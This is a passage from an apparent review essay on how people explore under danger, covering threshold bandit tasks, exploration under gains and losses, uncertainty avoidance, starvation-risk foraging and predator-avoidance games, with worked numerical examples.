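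The comparison was weak, however, because the other three rules ignored the position of the threshold. Participants could see the threshold in the first experiment and knew it was 50 in the second, so any rule that used this information had an advantage. The result makes it likely that people used the threshold, but it is less clear how they used it.

### Safe first, then maximize

A different way to use the threshold is to rule out every option that isn't safe enough, then take the most promising one left. Schulz and colleagues proposed this heuristic in 2016 after fitting decision trees, which predict an outcome through a series of yes-or-no questions, to people's choices. In their trees, the first question was about safety and the second was about the prospect of a high payoff.

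In the example above, this heuristic selects B. Option C fails the test of 3 standard deviations. Options A and B pass, since 7 − 1.2 = 5.8 and 8 − 3 = 5 are not below the threshold, and B has the higher predicted payoff of the two.

The fitted probability-of-being-safe rule hardly distinguishes between A and B. Their scores differ by about 0.001, which is tiny compared with a temperature of 0.1. Softmax gives A a 50% chance, B 49% and C 1%. At this temperature, which is close to the researchers' estimate, the rule avoids doubtful options and picks almost at random among the clearly safe ones, with no "then maximize" step.

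People do seem to look for higher payoffs among the safe options. In the first experiment, being a maximizer raised an option's odds of being picked about as much as being safe did. Schulz and colleagues also simulated players who used the probability-of-being-safe rule in the same task, with the length-scales and temperatures estimated for the participants. In the first experiment, the real participants earned more per pick than the simulated players, as one would expect if people look for higher payoffs among safe options and the simulated players do not. The cross-validated comparison of four rules did not include the safe-first heuristic, so how well it would predict individual picks is unknown.

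The participants also finished more rounds than the simulated players in both experiments. Schulz and colleagues take this as a sign that people may be even more averse to risk than the model. Another possible explanation is that the simulated players choose by softmax, which gives every option some chance, and on a grid of 121 squares the small chances add up. Suppose 11 squares are certainly safe and the other 110 each have an even chance of being safe. At a temperature of 0.11, a simulated player picks a doubtful square almost 10% of the time. Half of those picks end the round, so about 39% of rounds end before the player has completed ten picks. A real person can avoid all the doubtful squares and would then outlast the simulation without being any more averse to risk, because their mistakes are less random.

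In the risky rounds of the second experiment, the simulated players did worse than people on the second pick but then improved faster, and from about the ninth pick they were slightly ahead. They had explored more, which lowered their scores in the early picks. People's caution was therefore starting to lose them points just as the rounds ended. The gap was small, but it is consistent with people's neglect of expanders, and a longer round might have widened it.

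The two papers agree on the general picture but report different coefficients for the three sets, even though they appear to analyse the same participants. In the 2016 analysis, people did not survive longer than chance in the second experiment, but in the 2018 analysis they clearly did. If the samples are the same, the difference must come from how the researchers processed the data or defined chance, and the exact size of any one coefficient deserves little weight. The 2016 paper also calls rounds with a threshold "safe", while the 2018 paper uses that label for rounds without one.

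### How far people generalized

A person can stay above a threshold without generalizing, by returning to options that have already given high rewards. The first experiment could not rule this out. Averaged over the four choice rules, the model that learns about each option separately predicted people's choices better than the Gaussian process did, by 0.30 standard deviations. The two models did not differ significantly when both used the probability-of-being-safe rule.

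A model without generalization can do so well because it gives a high probability to repeating options that have turned out safe. It starts with the same prediction for every option, the median payoff, with a variance of 5. Suppose the median is 5, the threshold is 6, the noise variance is 1 and the person has just received a payoff of 8. The model's prediction for that option rises to 7.5 and its variance falls to 0.83, which gives the option a 95% chance of being safe. Each of the 20 untried options still has only a 33% chance. At a temperature of 0.1, the model gives a probability of about 96% that the person repeats the successful option. It therefore predicts well when people mostly return to options they know, but badly when they keep moving to untried neighbours.

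The second experiment provides better evidence of generalization. There the Gaussian process predicted picks better in both risky and risk-free rounds, by about 0.6 standard deviations in each. The estimated length-scale did not differ significantly between the two kinds of round. People seem to have made similar predictions with and without danger but acted on them differently.

In the first experiment, the median estimate of the length-scale was 4.43, while the true value was 1. Taken literally, this estimate means that people expected each payoff to apply about twice as far along the line as it did.

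Wu and colleagues found the reverse in searches without danger, where people generalized too little. Schulz's summary of his doctoral thesis, *Précis for “Towards a unifying theory of generalization”* (2018), reports simulations in which players assumed the wrong length-scale. Players who generalized too little recovered as they gathered more data, whereas those who generalized too far kept getting low scores. If the estimate of 4.43 is right, people made the more harmful mistake in the situation where it could end the search.

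There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. A model that does not generalize at all predicted the same picks equally well, so the picks contain little information about the length-scale. Schulz and colleagues say the participants did not generalize far beyond the options they had tried, which is hard to reconcile with a length-scale more than four times too large. The estimates for individuals were also not very consistent. In the second experiment, the correlation between people's length-scales in risky and risk-free rounds was only 0.36.

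People with larger estimated length-scales earned less in the first experiment (correlation −0.36, 95% confidence interval about −0.56 to −0.12). Schulz and colleagues attribute this to the need to stay safe, which often meant picking options close to known ones. Their explanation fits how the safe set is calculated, since assuming too large a length-scale makes dangerous options look safe. But danger can't be the only reason, because Goetmaeckers and colleagues found a similar, weaker correlation in a search with no threshold. Carelessness could also produce the correlation, because clicking around without much thought lowers the score and leads to long jumps, which a Gaussian process can fit with a large length-scale.

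The distance between picks is not a clear sign of caution either. People stay near their previous pick even in searches without danger, and in the second experiment they stayed no closer in risky rounds than in risk-free ones. In Goetmaeckers and colleagues' truffle-hunting task, adding a preference for nearby squares raised the model's accuracy in all three experiments, from 0.22 to 0.38 in the first.

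None of the models that Schulz and colleagues compared included a preference for searching locally. Options near a good one are usually also likely to be safe, so the probability-of-being-safe rule may have matched people's choices partly because of a search habit unrelated to safety. That habit cannot explain the rule's whole advantage, though, because people searched just as locally in risk-free rounds, where the rule did no better than the others.

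### Stakes, repetition and follow-up studies

Crossing the threshold cost participants only a few cents and a new round usually followed, so they could learn from the accident, for example by noticing how suddenly payoffs can drop between neighbouring options. A person facing real ruin could not learn this way. The low stakes could have made people bolder than they would be with more to lose, or more cautious, because repeating a safe option may have been the quickest way to finish a 12-minute job.

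The revealed starting option also meant that participants never had to decide whether to make a first pick with no safe option in view. The experiments therefore measure how people explore from a known safe option, but not how they find a first one.

No direct replication of the threshold task seems to have appeared since 2018. In the nearest follow-up on danger, Mahajan and colleagues used a different task, where people in virtual reality chose whether to approach or withdraw. They proposed that uncertainty changes how strongly a separate fear system influences choices, and their model captured both choices and reaction times. Their result supports the general idea that people adjust their caution as they learn, but they did not test the probability-of-being-safe rule.

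Schulz and colleagues called for experiments with more levels of danger and for rules with different degrees of risk aversion. Longer rounds would be just as useful because they would give people a reason to enlarge the safe set. Adding the safe-first heuristic and a preference for nearby options to the comparison would also help separate caution from habit.

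## When people approach the unknown and when they avoid it

People who had to stay above a threshold mostly ignored the options that could have enlarged their safe set. A general dislike of the unfamiliar would explain this, but so would a reasonable fear of ending the round. Experiments in which no choice can end the round help separate these explanations, but their results vary. Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues note in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* that some studies have found that people seek uncertainty, while others have found that they ignore or avoid it.

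### Gains and losses in the horizon task

The horizon task, which Wang and Wilson also used, separates a preference for the unknown from a plan to use what one learns. In some games, the four instructed picks include one try on one slot machine and three on the other, so the first is less familiar. The instructions are necessary because people choosing freely keep returning to the machine that pays well, so it also becomes the one they know best.

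When a player has only one free pick, they can't use anything they learn from it, so a preference for the less familiar machine shows uncertainty seeking. If the preference is stronger when the player has six free picks, the increase is directed exploration.

Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017), in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, had the same people play for gains and for losses. In one block of games, each pick of a machine added 1 to 99 points, and in the other it subtracted 1 to 99. The researchers analysed the first free pick of 34 people, after excluding five who performed at or below chance. For each condition they estimated the information bonus, which is the number of points a player would give up to try the less familiar machine, and the decision noise, which is how variable the choices were.

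Both were larger when six picks remained, and the increase was about the same for losses as for gains, so people used directed and random exploration to a similar extent with losses and gains. Losses also raised the information bonus regardless of how many picks remained, so people leaned further towards the less familiar machine even when they could not use the information. The evidence for this extra uncertainty seeking is moderate. A simple comparison of choices gave a one-sided p-value of 0.046, and the probability of a larger bonus under losses was 98.7% in the fitted model.

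Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, seems to predict this result, but not how it changes with the size of the losses. The theory holds that each additional point matters less than the one before, for gains and losses alike. An uncertain gain is therefore worth less than a sure gain equal to its average, and an uncertain loss hurts less than a sure loss equal to its average. This effect should be strongest for small amounts, so people should favour the less familiar machine more when losses are around 40 points than when they are around 60, but Krueger and colleagues found the opposite.

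They propose instead that people start with an expectation and revise it as they see payoffs. Suppose a player expects any machine to take about 40 points and gives this expectation as much weight as one pick. Both machines have so far taken 60 points per pick, one after a single pick and the other after three. The player's estimates are

less familiar: (−40 − 60)/2 = −50, more familiar: (−40 − 3 × 60)/4 = −55.

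The less familiar machine looks 5 points better. If the player expects a gain of 40 and both machines have paid 60, the estimates are 50 for the less familiar machine and 55 for the other, so the less familiar one looks 5 points worse. In both cases the bias disappears when the payoffs match the expectation and grows as they move away from it, which is consistent with the data.

This player neither likes nor dislikes uncertainty itself. If they seem to like the unknown when facing losses, or dislike it when facing gains, that comes from their guess about an unfamiliar option's outcome. A cook who refuses an unfamiliar mushroom may likewise expect it to be bad, and if so would change their mind on learning that most mushrooms in that wood are edible.

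### Why losses make people switch more

Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, looked at a much longer series of choices. They reanalysed data from 198 people who each worked through 12 problems. Each problem was a series of 100 choices between an option with a fixed payoff and one with two possible payoffs, and people had to discover the payoffs by choosing. Four problems involved only gains, four only losses, and four both.

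Lejarraga and Hertwig counted each switch between the options as exploration. Sixty-three percent of participants switched more often when facing losses, and 35% switched more often when facing gains. The difference was small on any given trial. It was largest at the start and first reversed at trial 62. Switching is an imperfect measure of exploration, since someone who has already tried both options twenty times learns little by switching again.

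Loss aversion does not seem to be the reason. In mixed problems where the fixed payoff was a gain, people who had switched more under gains took the risky option 44% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had switched more under losses. Where the fixed payoff was a loss, the figures were 28% and 27%. The best-fitting model did not include loss aversion. It was a version of "win-stay, lose-shift", a rule that repeats a choice if the payoff was at least as high as the previous one and otherwise switches. The typical fitted probability of switching was 63% after a drop in payoff and 42% after any other result.

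That rule describes how people switched, but not why they switched more when facing losses. Lejarraga and Hertwig offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may keep looking until they find something good enough, and in a problem with only losses, nothing may seem good enough. Or they may want to know each option's worst outcome before choosing.

In *Framing the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off* (2024), Danwitz, Hosch and von Helversen used a bandit task with ten boxes and 70 picks per round. The average box paid 50 points in gain rounds, 0 in mixed rounds and −50 in loss rounds. Before analysing the choices of 62 people, the researchers simulated players who weighed losses more heavily than gains, and these players switched boxes less in loss rounds. Real people switched more in loss rounds than in gain or mixed rounds, and their choices were more random.

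The researchers then estimated what people expected from boxes they had not yet tried, and found that these expectations were too low in gain rounds and too high in loss rounds. They also simulated players whose expectations were wrong by 15 points, and these players reproduced the main features of the results. For example, a player in a gain round who expects 35 from an untried box may settle for one that pays 45, although most boxes pay more. In a loss round, a player who expects −35 may abandon a box that pays −40, although most boxes are worse.

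Krueger and colleagues inferred the same kind of error. It may have come from the practice round, which was always mixed and could have led people to expect payoffs near zero. But wrong expectations do not explain all of Danwitz and colleagues' findings. People who were more loss-averse in a separate coin-toss game also had a larger increase in switching from gain rounds to loss rounds, with a correlation of 0.31. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* similarly reports that more loss-averse people explored more when a choice included options with a history of punishment. Lejarraga and Hertwig found no such link, though they measured loss aversion differently, so its role remains unsettled.

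*Exploration in Domains with Gains or Losses*, by Danwitz, reports two later online experiments on how people respond when a round turns out richer or poorer than earlier ones. In poorer rounds people explored more, mainly because their behaviour became noisier. In richer rounds they explored less because they were less optimistic about uncertain options, and in gain rounds this made them miss lucrative ones. More switching under losses therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more careful search for information, and its effect on earnings varies. People did better under gains than under losses in these experiments, but the reverse was true in 2024.

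### Exploring four tables of cards

In all these tasks, people earn payoffs while they explore, so those who seem to avoid the unknown may just be choosing the better payoff. Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026), in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, removed payoffs from the exploration phase. Their 194 participants explored a simulated room with two decks of cards on each of four tables. The cards came in two colours, such as orange and blue, and participants had to learn which deck on each table held more of each colour.

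On every trial, the computer offered two of the four tables, and the participant picked one and turned over a card from one of its decks. This exploration phase ended without warning after at least ten trials, and about 54 on average. Participants could not shorten it. They learned which colour earned money only after it ended, so no card was good or bad news while they were exploring. They then chose a deck on each table and received 25 cents for every correct choice.

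To measure what a participant still had to learn about a table, Abir and colleagues used entropy. If p is the probability that the first deck has more orange cards than the second, given the cards seen so far, then the uncertainty about the table is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H is measured in nats. It is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is one half. Overall uncertainty is the sum of H for the two tables on offer, so it cannot exceed 1.39 nats. The researchers calculated p for an ideal observer who remembers every card and initially treats all proportions of orange as equally likely.

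People generally chose the table with the higher uncertainty (H). The difference in H between the tables predicted their choices better than the number of cards they had already seen at each table. It also predicted them better than expected information gain, the amount by which the next card should reduce H, even though expected information gain is the better guide to what to sample next. But when overall uncertainty was above about 1.28 nats, as it was in about 22% of trials, people preferred the table with the lower H.

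A threshold of 1.28 nats is close to the maximum. After one orange card from the first deck, the ideal observer's p rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and H falls from 0.69 to 0.64. Two tables with one card each add up to 1.27 nats, just below the threshold, while one such table and one untouched table add up to 1.33, which is above it. The typical participant therefore tended to return to a table with one card showing when the alternative was a table they knew nothing about. Above the threshold, even an ideal observer could be at most about 73% sure about either table. The total can also exceed the threshold later in a round if the cards at a table cancel out.

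The difference in H between two tables above the threshold is never more than about 0.11 nats. A reviewer asked whether people would also avoid uncertainty when the difference was larger. Abir and colleagues replied that overall uncertainty limits the possible differences in any task with a finite amount to learn, and agreed that people might behave differently in a task without such a limit. The threshold of 1.28 nats was estimated from choices in this task and varied from person to person, so it is not a constant of human psychology. *Nonlinear modulation of human exploration by distinct sources of uncertainty* also reports, from experiments in a different setting with 1,001 and 747 people, that exploration does not simply increase with uncertainty.

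### Costs, benefits and limited memory

Avoiding the more uncertain table slows learning in principle, but Abir and colleagues found that people who avoided uncertainty more when it was high did slightly better on the test. This is because they also approached uncertainty more strongly the rest of the time (a correlation of 0.43), and approaching it went with better scores. Among people with the same tendency to approach, the stronger avoiders did worse. According to the paper's summary, the strategy doesn't impair learning, but this holds only if one ignores how strongly people approached uncertainty.

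Avoiding the unknown may save mental effort. People took longer to choose when the two tables were close in uncertainty, and those who deliberated longer did better on the test, so good choices seem to require effort. Abir and colleagues argue that comparing the tables is especially hard when people know almost nothing about either, and that returning to the better-known one avoids some of that work.

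Abir and colleagues could not test directly whether avoidance saves time, because the choices that prompt it are also the hardest, so they relied on evidence from a related habit. People often returned to the table they had chosen last, and they made these choices faster. Those who had a stronger habit of repeating choices also avoided uncertainty more when it was high. Forgetting had a different effect. When a long time had passed since people last explored the tables on offer, they chose more randomly instead of shifting towards the better-known table. This makes it less likely that avoidance is merely a breakdown in decision-making. It is still unknown which mental limit causes avoidance. Abir and colleagues suspect working memory, but they have no data on it.

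*Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off with exploitation* (Alméras, Chambon and Wyart, 2026) provides independent support. Participants, in three groups of 27, 27 and 31, sampled coloured shapes from two bags. In one condition, they learned only at the end which bag they had to identify. The best strategy was always to sample the bag they were less sure about. Most people began by drawing repeatedly from one bag until they were about 75% sure of its main colour, then did the same with the other, and only later followed the best strategy. When every draw earned points, this opening phase largely disappeared, but so did the preference for the uncertain bag.

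People who began with repeated draws were also better at identifying the bags at the end. Alméras and colleagues suggest that they were saving the effort of updating two beliefs in parallel. If so, they were finishing one task before starting the next, which an observer who saw only the first few picks might mistake for a fear of the unknown. The same may be true of the card tables, where people who returned to a table with one card were continuing something they had started.

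If limited memory causes this behaviour, developers have no reason to copy it in a machine. A program that stores every card and computes H exactly can go to the more uncertain table from the first trial. An AI agent that loses track of earlier results during a long task might benefit from finishing one part before starting another, but its developers would need to show this for the agent itself.

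### When a loss ends the search

None of these results suggests a general aversion to the unknown. People sought out uncertain tables on most trials when nothing was at stake, and they sampled more when options took away points. But they searched timidly when there was a threshold. A plausible explanation is that people treat a loss they can make up for later differently from one that takes away their remaining picks. An explorer who only loses points can use what the bad result revealed on the next pick, but one whose round ends has no chance to use it.

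The ten-trial example from the first section shows how large the difference can be. A single try on trial 1 had to yield 12.7 to break even, because a bad result ended the round. If a bad result yielded nothing but let the round continue, 6.7 would be enough. For an explorer who can keep using a good option, the same change lowers the break-even payoff from 6.7 to 6.07. The difference follows from the rules of the task, so it would affect a machine as well as a person.

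This explanation is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, including the number of options and whether people started with a safe one. The closest to a direct comparison is Schulz and colleagues' second experiment, in which people explored more widely in rounds without a threshold. In the 2016 analysis, they also stayed slightly closer to the starting square when there was a threshold. But they didn't tend to expand the safe set in either kind of round, so the danger of ending the round can't fully explain their timid search. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people may have carried the idea that payoffs below 50 are bad into rounds where such payoffs did no special harm.

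Viscusi and DeAngelis (2018), in *Decision irrationalities involving deadly risks*, studied bandit tasks with two options in which the first failure ends the game. They point out that uncertainty about the odds can improve the chance of long-term survival. Suppose option A has an 80% chance of survival on every pick. Option B is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 60% chance of survival per pick. On the first pick, both offer 80%. Over ten picks, someone who stays with A survives with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, while someone who stays with B survives with a probability of

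0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ = 50%.

Each successful pick makes it more likely that B is the safe kind, whereas A stays as dangerous as before.

In the experiments with independent choices, a slim majority of participants preferred the option with more uncertain odds. In those with interdependent choices, people avoided uncertain odds more than they should have, and they did not improve over a series of rounds. A loss that ends the game therefore does not deter everyone from the unknown, but it can deter people too much. In the threshold task, by contrast, the starting option was almost perfectly safe, so trying another could do little to improve the chance of survival.

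A modified horizon task could test the explanation. Some machines would occasionally give a payoff below a marked line, and each group of people would face a different consequence, so that no one carried habits from one version to another. In the first group, a payoff below the line would have no further consequence. In the second, it would end the game. In the third, the player would be fined what the remaining picks would have earned on the familiar machine, but could keep playing. Someone who went back to the familiar machine after the fine would finish with the same total as someone whose game had ended, so the loss would be the same size in the second and third groups.

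If people avoid the less familiar machine because they might lose their remaining picks, the second group should choose it less often than the third when six picks remain, and the two groups should not differ when only one remains. If both groups avoid it equally in the longer games, the size of the loss is the more likely reason for their caution.

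## Keeping reserves and avoiding predators

In the threshold task, one payoff below the line ended the round no matter how much the player had already earned. For someone living off a reserve, a failed hunt hardly matters while plenty of food is stored, but it may be fatal once the food is gone. How cautious to be then depends on how close the person is to running out of energy or meeting a predator.

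### Starvation probability

In biology, homeostasis means keeping an internal quantity, such as energy or body temperature, within safe limits. Some tests of AI agents also use this idea. Homeostasis is usually compared to a thermostat, which reacts only once the temperature is already wrong. Korn and Bach suspected that people look further ahead, estimating the chance that their reserve will run out and making choices that reduce that chance. Their 2015 foraging game tested this idea against economic models in which only the final outcome matters.

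Twenty-two students made 480 choices between two places to forage. They had already made the same 480 choices presented as casino wheels, where one sector showed the chance of winning nothing. In the foraging version, they had to work out the chance of starving from their energy, the odds and the number of days. They never saw the results of their choices. Starving carried no penalty beyond a payoff of zero, so someone who wanted the highest average earnings had no reason to give starving extra weight.

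The economic models valued an option by its average payoff, sometimes adjusted for the spread and skew of the payoffs, or by a utility formula that distorts the probabilities. The simplest of the rival models was

V = EV + ξ·p,

where EV is the average final payoff, p is the probability of starving and ξ is a weight, which is negative for people who try to avoid starvation.

For example, suppose a player starts with two points, loses one point a day, and must stay three days at one of two places. Each day, place A has a 40% chance of yielding four points, and place B has a 60% chance of yielding two. The player would finish with an average of 3.58 points at A and 2.57 at B, but the chance of starving is 36% at A and only 16% at B. A player who cares only about the average goes to A. In the model above, the player goes to B if ξ is below about −5, meaning that each percentage point of starvation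 risk counts for more than 0.05 points of average payoff.

Models that included the probability of starving predicted choices best in both the casino and the foraging game. Korn and Bach estimated a 94% probability that this type of model is the most common one in the population, although it was the best for only 11 of the 22 participants. People gave more weight to starving in the foraging game than to winning nothing in the casino. But everyone played the casino version first, so practice might explain some of that difference.

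Loss aversion can't explain the result, because none of the options involved a loss. But Korn and Bach acknowledge that a utility formula with a special penalty for ending up with nothing could explain it. The experiment therefore shows that people give extra weight to reaching zero, but not that they do so for biological reasons.

### When the cautious choice is a gamble

A forager can sometimes lower its chance of starving by choosing the riskier option. Suppose it uses two points of energy a day and starves if its reserve is zero at the end of any day. Gathering berries always yields one point. Hunting has a 25% chance of yielding four points and otherwise yields nothing, so it also yields one point on average. Help will arrive in two days. The table shows the chance of starving before then if the forager makes the best choice on the second day.

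| Reserve | Gather today | Hunt today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0% | 56% |
| 2 points | 75% | 75% |
| 1 point | 100% | 75% |

With three points, the forager can gather twice and still have one point left. A hunt today would probably fail and leave one point, so the forager would have to hunt again tomorrow. The chance that both hunts fail is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. With one point, gathering means certain starvation, so hunting is safer even though it usually fails. With two points, the forager needs one successful hunt and can attempt it on either day.

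A forager who always chose the steadier option would certainly starve when they had one point, and one who always chose the more variable option would risk starving needlessly when they had three.

The best choice also depends on how many days remain. If help is three days away, a forager with three points should hunt today. The chance of starving is then 56%, compared with 75% after gathering, because a forager who hunts now can survive one failure and try again. A forager who looked only one day ahead would see no difference between the choices, since neither can use up three points in a day.

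Risk-sensitive foraging theory, which biologists developed for animals, similarly predicts that an animal should switch to a more variable option if the steady one can't supply enough energy in time. A hungry bird in winter, for example, should take more risks as night approaches. According to Korn and Bach, the evidence from animals is mixed.

The argument also applies to options with unknown odds. If every familiar option leads to ruin, trying an unfamiliar one that has some chance of working is the cautious choice.

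### Planning five days ahead

Working out the best choice for several days ahead takes a lot of calculation, so people might use a shortcut. Korn and Bach (2018), in *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making*, tested this with a game in which players had to survive five days in a "forest". Each day they chose whether to wait or search for food, then saw the result. The weather was equally likely to be either of two types, and it determined the chance of finding food and the amount. Players lost one energy point for waiting and two for a failed search. The computer picked ten forests at random, and players earned 1.50 Swiss francs for each of these they had survived, however much energy they had left.

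The researchers computed the optimal policy by working backwards from the last day, as one can for the forager above. They compared it with ten simpler predictors of people's choices, including the size of the possible gain, the average gain, the player's energy, whether waiting would mean starvation, and "win-stay, lose-shift".

The chance of finding food that day was the best single predictor of people's choices, both for 28 people in a brain scanner and for 21 others outside it. It is a good shortcut, even though it ignores the amount of food, the reserve and the days remaining. Simulated players who relied on it starved 15% of the time, compared with more than 17% for every other shortcut. In the threshold task, the rule that best predicted people's choices also used one probability and ignored how large a payoff might be.

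But among the 28 people in the scanner, the optimal policy explained some choices that the shortcut did not. The evidence from the smaller group was less clear, because one of two statistical methods could not distinguish the optimal policy from a simple rule based on whether waiting would lead to starvation. In both groups, a policy with a five-day horizon fitted people's choices better than policies with shorter or longer ones.

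In about 19% of trials, the shortcut and the optimal policy led to opposite choices. People who followed the shortcut in these trials decided about 0.09 seconds faster. Korn and Bach suggest that people start with the shortcut and plan further when it leaves them unsure. Some planning is essential when a player is close to zero points. With one point and a 10% chance of finding food, a player who followed only the shortcut would wait and certainly starve.

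A newer version of the game adds predators. In *Context-dependent feature modulation shapes human decision policies in approach–avoidance conflicts* (Golowin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), 29 people tried to survive eight days in each of 72 forests. They lost three points if they met a predator while foraging, and in every forest the weather that offered the better chance of food was also more dangerous.

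Four simple features together predicted choices better than the optimal policy did: the chance of food, the chance of meeting a predator, whether the player had only one energy point left, and whether they had enough energy to wait out the remaining days. The last two had particularly strong effects, so people did adjust to how close they were to starving. The optimal policy still helped predict choices when the researchers put it in one model with these features. Players who followed it more closely also survived more forests (a correlation of 0.49).

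### When a predator may wake

A reserve protects a forager against bad luck, but the forager can also lose the reserve itself. In *Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2014), players collected tokens on a grid while a predator slept in one corner. The opposite corner was safe. If the predator woke and caught them, they lost all their tokens from that round. A coloured frame showed which of three predators was present, and players had to learn from experience how likely each one was to catch them (20%, 50% or 80%).

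In three experiments with 24, 25 and 19 people, players facing more dangerous predators kept further away, spent more time in safety and collected tokens more slowly. These differences grew during a round as tokens accumulated. A growing store therefore made people more careful, whereas in the starvation example a larger store makes a failed hunt less dangerous. By many measures, people barely distinguished between the two more dangerous predators late in a round.

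A fourth experiment compared seven epilepsy patients who had damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, with 12 healthy people. The patients were less cautious, and when the predator woke, it caught them 96% of the time, versus 72% for the healthy group. On average, the two groups estimated the danger similarly, so misjudging it does not explain the overall difference. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only seven patients and all of them took epilepsy drugs that might reduce anxiety.

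Howlett and colleagues designed a game to measure how players' caution changes with their distance from a wolf. Forty adults played 18 games each, and the wolf caught them in about four on average. A model with diminishing value for each extra step away from the wolf fitted their choices better than one with equal value for every step. At the model's average parameter values, moving from one step away to two is worth about eight times as much as moving from seven to eight. In an exploratory analysis, people who reported more physical symptoms of anxiety responded more evenly to distance, caring relatively more than others about a wolf that was still far away.

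### Why waiting can pay

Animals and people often pause before approaching a reward in a dangerous place. Psychologists call this behavioural inhibition, and drugs that relieve anxiety reduce it. Bach (2015) argues in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations* that pausing makes sense if danger is greatest just after the reward appears, even if the animal learns nothing while it waits and the reward may disappear. For example, food that attracts prey may also alert a predator, which loses interest after waiting in vain.

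Suppose a token appears at time 0 and is still there after t seconds with a probability of e^(−0.8t). This gives it an average life of 1.25 seconds, as in Bach's game. Suppose the chance of capture starts at p and falls quickly, as p·e^(−4t). A player who already holds n tokens can then expect to gain

Z = e^(−0.8t) − n·p·e^(−4t)

by going at time t. Waiting lowers the expected loss from capture, but it also lowers the chance of getting the token. The best time to go is when waiting a moment longer would save exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

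t = ln(5np)/3.2,

or immediately if 5np is 1 or less.

A player should wait longer when capture is more likely or would lose them more tokens. With four tokens at stake and p = 0.3, the best delay is 0.56 seconds, which gains 0.51 tokens on average, whereas going at once loses 0.2. The best delay falls to 0.34 seconds if only two tokens are at stake, and to 0.22 seconds if four are at stake but p = 0.1.

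If the danger does not fade, waiting only wastes time. With four tokens at stake and a constant 10% chance of capture, going at once gains 0.6 tokens on average, compared with 0.24 after waiting 0.56 seconds.

In Bach's game, the predator was equally likely to wake at any moment, so waiting did not reduce the danger. The token also had about an 8% chance of disappearing with each extra tenth of a second. But when players went for a token, they waited longer if the predator was more dangerous or if they had more tokens to lose. Bach found this in four experiments with 20, 21, 22 and 20 people.

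Several other explanations for the delay fit less well. Players could learn nothing by waiting, and they could decide before a token appeared whether to go for it. In one experiment, Bach replaced the predator with "static noise" that wiped out the tokens. Danger and possible losses still increased the delay by about as much, although people were faster overall (an average of 0.50 seconds, compared with 0.58 with the predator). In another experiment, players used a joystick, and the delay occurred before they started to move, so it probably arose while they were planning the movement.

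These results match the theory's predictions, but they do not show that people believed the danger faded. Bach inferred what such a belief would have to be from the same delays it was supposed to explain. In *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, Bach (2016) looked for more direct evidence.

An experiment with 38 people tested whether the pause is a fixed reflex. Half the players started each trial in a safe place, and the others started in the open, where the predator could catch them while they hesitated. Those in the open went for the tokens about 0.15 seconds sooner. They also sped up more with practice, by 0.046 seconds between the first two blocks, compared with 0.008 for those who started in safety. The predator woke less often for the players who started in the open, which may have contributed to the overall difference. Their faster improvement is better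 evidence that people adjust the pause to its consequences, though a separate fear system like the one Mahajan and colleagues propose could still play a part.

In another experiment, 20 people played the usual game and a version in which they were always safe and earned money by pressing a key when they thought the predator was awake. Tokens appeared in the safe version, but players couldn't collect them and knew they were irrelevant. People still pressed the key most often just after a token appeared, as if they expected rewards to attract predators. Feedback had only a small effect. Bach estimated that the share of presses unrelated to the tokens rose from 35% in the first block to 41% in the second.

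People might also have pressed the key because something had just moved on the screen. A version with meaningless flashes in place of tokens would help rule this out. If players do hold the belief, it can be a learning trap. Bach points out that they have little chance to discover the mistake in the ordinary game, because they could only find out by approaching early.

### Checking for danger

In the games described so far, players could avoid a threat but could not look for it. *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat* (Trier, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which players controlled a fish that could forage, check part of the surrounding water for a predator, or hide. A predator took 10, 15 or 20 seconds to arrive, and the fish lost a life if it was not hiding by then. Foraging took 1.5 seconds and a check took half a second, so checking left less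 time for foraging.

The researchers explored the data from 374 people, then registered their hypotheses in advance and tested them on 702 others. Their measures of vigilance included the share of active time a player spent checking, how soon the player started checking, and how early the player found the predator. People checked more and foraged less when predators were fast, and did the reverse when food was plentiful.

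Players who checked more for predators did not always do better. Women checked more than men and found predators sooner, but predators also caught them more often and they earned less. One reason may be that getting caught makes people check more, as it did across the whole sample. This checking then reduced the risk. Trier and colleagues also suggest that men may have had more practice with video games.

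People who scored higher on a questionnaire about behavioural apathy spent less time checking and hiding, and earned slightly more. They were more likely to finish a round of checks once they had started, instead of switching between checking and foraging. The correlation between apathy and this pattern of behaviour was only about 0.09, so a person's apathy score predicts very little about how they will behave.

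The results for anxiety and compulsive checking relied heavily on self-reports collected afterwards. People with more physical symptoms of anxiety were more likely to report that they had avoided checking because they didn't want to decide when to hide. People who check compulsively in daily life reported disorganized checking and hid for longer, but the prediction that they would be more vigilant in the game failed in the larger sample. So did the prediction that people who find uncertainty hard to tolerate would adjust less to the amount of food.

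The sample also lacks the least cautious players. Trier and colleagues excluded anyone who checked fewer than 40 times or was caught by predators more than nine times. They took this as a sign of inattention, but some of these people may have been reckless.

### Known odds and unknown options

Foragers and explorers face the same basic trade-off, because a choice that brings a large reward now may leave them with no choices later. But most of these games don't include an option with unknown odds. Players could see the odds in both of Korn and Bach's games and in Golowin and colleagues' version. Players of the 2014 predator game had to learn the odds, but two of the groups played 480 or 600 practice rounds before the main test.

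Korn and Bach note that rare events tend to influence choices less when people learn about them from experience than when they read the odds. Someone who has foraged 20 times in a place with a 5% risk of disaster on each trip has a 36% chance of never having seen one. That person may well be less careful than a participant who can read the risk off a chart.

In Trier and colleagues' game, checking is closer to exploration, because players give up food to gain information. But checking itself is harmless, whereas an explorer often has to try the dangerous option to learn about it.

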